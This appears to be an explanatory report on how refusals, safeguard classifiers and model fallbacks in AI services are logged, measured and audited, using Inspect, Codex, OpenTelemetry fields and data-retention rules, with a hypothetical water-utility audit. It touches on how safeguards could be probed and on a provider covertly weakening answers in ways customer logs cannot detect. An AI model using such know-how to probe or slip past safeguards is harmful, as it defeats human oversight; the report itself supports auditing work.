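The share of work a safeguard affected is just as easy to misread. Artificial Analysis counted tasks for Fable 5, while Anthropic's figure of less than 5 percent referred to sessions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4 percent of the output tokens. A long task with one blocked step counts as a whole affected task, but may add very little to the share of tokens. The figures for Agents' Last Exam have a similar problem. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, but the combined pass rate of 22.0 percent fits the two models' separate rates only if Opus 4.8 took over in about 15 percent. The 35 and 15 percent figures probably count different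 things.

### What Inspect keeps and what it loses

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute, can record both refusals and fallbacks. If no fallback model answers, Inspect gives the response the stop reason "content_filter" and keeps Claude's explanation and every category that triggered the block. The task then normally gets a score of zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this zero looks the same as one from a genuine failure.

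A tester can turn on "fail_on_refusal" to record an error that lists the model and the category instead. But the first error stops the whole evaluation by default, so the tester also has to set Inspect to continue after errors. Two testers could also report different refusal rates for the same model, because one of Inspect's ready-made agents retries a refused step three times by default and another doesn't retry at all.

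When a fallback model answers, Inspect records the requested model, the fallback model and the number of requests the fallback model served. This number includes later turns that Claude's API sends straight to the fallback model, so it is not a count of refusals. Inspect records those turns with an empty list of handoffs.

According to UK AISI's Inspect page, once a fallback model has answered, the API doesn't report the category of the refusal that led to the switch. Anthropic's documentation does show a category in the fallback marker, so the Inspect page may be out of date. Anthropic charges for early refusals in only some categories, and without the category Inspect can't tell when these charges apply, so it leaves them out. Its cost estimates can therefore be too low, and testers may spend more than the limit they set.

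Inspect uses "content_filter" so that testers can compare providers, but a shared label can cover very different events. If a program converts all of Google's finish reasons for blocked answers to "content_filter", an answer that quoted too much of a novel looks the same in the log as one that Google flagged as child abuse material. The Pydantic AI library has an option, described in Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error*, that turns every response with this label into an error, even if the provider returned part of an answer or a written refusal.

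An easy remedy is to store the provider's original value next to the common label. Analysts can then count events by label and still check the original value when someone asks what happened.

An old log may also show no refusals because the software failed to report them. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix from 15 October that made Inspect report refusals from Grok and Meta's Muse models when testers reached them through a gateway called LiteLLM. Someone comparing logs from September and November could mistake the effect of this fix for a change in the models.

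### What an auditor needs

The water utility's auditor has to reconstruct a single night, which takes more detail than a benchmark score. Suppose Fable 5 was describing the malware when an output classifier stopped it, and Opus 4.8 finished the answer. A complete record would need these fields, here with invented values:

| Field | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID | req_7f3a | The provider creates it and the application can save it |
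| Time | 02:14:07 UTC | Both |
| Model requested and model used | Fable 5, Opus 4.8 | Both, if the provider names the second model |
| Safeguard and policy version | Output classifier, version 12 | The provider |
| Category | "cyber" | The provider |
| Action | Stopped the answer and switched models | The provider |
| Text already shown | The first 40 words | The application |
| What the user was told | "Another model finished this answer" | The application |

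The provider doesn't know what the monitoring tool showed the engineer, and the tool's developer doesn't know which version of the classifier was running.

The *request ID* links the two halves of the record. Since early October, Inspect has logged it for every model call, including retries, even if the tester hasn't chosen to save the raw API exchange. This is a sensible default because people often learn they need an ID only after something has gone wrong.

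The *version* matters because a provider can change a safeguard without renaming the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the returned model scored 54.8 percent on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the new classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. An auditor who knew only the model's name would conclude that Fable 5 had become worse at programming.

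The *text already shown* is only part of how far the work had got. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In a typical case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. An auditor who sees only "blocked" in a log entry could assume that nothing had happened. If the utility's agent was stopped at a similar point, it might already have changed a setting on the monitoring server.

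The last field shows whether anyone could have reacted. If the log recorded only which model was used, the unannounced Codex switch of February 2026 would look the same as a later one that Codex announced.

### Codex logs and a common standard

Codex can export logs of user prompts, decisions to approve or deny tool calls, the results of those calls, and network connections that its proxy allowed or blocked (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's security team uses these logs to investigate alerts. An ordinary security log might show that a program tried to reach an unknown server, while the Codex logs also show what the user had asked for and whether a safeguard blocked the connection.

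These events cover an agent's actions better than they cover a provider's intervention in an answer. If the reviewer stopped the utility's agent from copying a rule, the export would include the approval decision. OpenAI's list doesn't include an event for a classifier stopping an answer or for a switch to another model.

Codex exports its logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. In OpenTelemetry, a *span* is the record of a single operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a call to an AI model. It recommends recording the response ID, the finish reasons and the exact name of the model that answered. It also has fields for the model requested and the type of any error.

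A tool that followed these conventions would have caught the February switch in Codex, because the two model names would have differed. It would also record a refusal by Claude, but only in the finish reason. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so the error field would be empty.

The conventions for this span have no field for the safeguard, its version, the policy category or the message to the user. They were still in development when OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository, so later versions may add some of these fields.

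A Microsoft format covers part of the gap. Microsoft's OpenTelemetry package can attach a separate span for each safeguard to the operation it checked, which would let an auditor see which of several safeguards acted. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* lists fields for the policy's ID, name and version, and for the category and severity of the risk. AI providers could return these fields with a block. It also lists an optional numerical score, which should stay in the provider's own log because it would help someone probing the safeguard.

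### Who keeps the record

The utility's log of blocked requests would contain details of its network and of an infection it may not have made public. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and answers unless a developer opts in, and warn that both are likely to contain personal data.

None of the eight fields in the auditor's table requires the full prompt, so a provider could keep the fields for a year and delete the prompt immediately. The auditor could then establish that a safeguard had acted, but would need the prompt to judge whether it should have. The best compromise is probably for the utility to keep the prompt and the provider to keep the decision, with the request ID linking them.

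Providers also want to keep the text, partly because some attackers spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests, and a safeguard can't detect the pattern without a record of earlier requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from 9 June 2026 the company kept prompts and answers for Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days on every platform that offered them, which ruled out zero data retention.

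Anthropic's data retention rule prevented at least one independent test of Fable 5. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, so that its private tasks don't leak. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms also had trouble with the rule.

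Both companies have since proposed ways to look for patterns without holding customers' text:

- OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find misuse across related requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.
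- Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers could use their own encryption keys and decide who reviews flagged activity.

Willing's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered models* still describes the standard policies as the normal terms for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and says the new system will arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic offered eligible customers Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until then.

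Customer-held storage would suit the utility's auditor, who could read the text without asking Anthropic for it. It is less reassuring if the customer is the suspect or an intruder has taken over the customer's account. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. An intruder with enough access might delete the evidence, so the provider should keep at least a record of each decision, even without the text.

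If OpenAI limits an account because its narrow signal wrongly flagged the customer, and the company holds none of the flagged requests, its staff may have nothing to review on appeal. The customer would have to supply the text, and could do so only if the signal identified which requests to look up.

The company that made the model doesn't always hold the provider's half of the record. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic processes the data on its own API and in Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon processes it on Amazon Bedrock. If the monitoring tool used Claude through Bedrock, the auditor would have to start with Amazon's retention rules. The engineer, an ordinary user of the tool, may have only a screenshot.

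### What the customer's log can't show

All of these records depend on the provider reporting what it did. The customer's log contains the text of the answer and any values returned with it. If a provider secretly weakens an answer, as Anthropic did with some of Fable 5's answers in June, those values look normal. An instruction secretly added to the prompt might raise the input count, but only if the provider included it in the count. A change to the model's internal activity can leave every field unchanged.

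Repeated testing doesn't help much when the safeguard acts rarely. Suppose it weakens 0.03 percent of answers and cuts the success rate on those from 80 to 40 percent. The overall score then falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. If a tester guessed which subject triggers the safeguard and wrote 100 questions about it, and the safeguard weakened half the answers, the score would fall from 80 to 60, but the tester would have no way to know that it should have been 80. Mercor could explain its 10-point drop because it had an earlier score for comparison and could see the switches to Opus 4.8.

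Saving the answers is still worthwhile. If the provider later admits what it did and gives the affected request IDs, the utility can find the weakened code and replace it.

Until then, the only evidence of the intervention is in the provider's log, if the provider kept one. An auditor with access to that log could sample the weakened answers, rerun the same prompts with the safeguard off, and measure the difference. If the provider had deleted the prompts, the customer could supply them from its own records.
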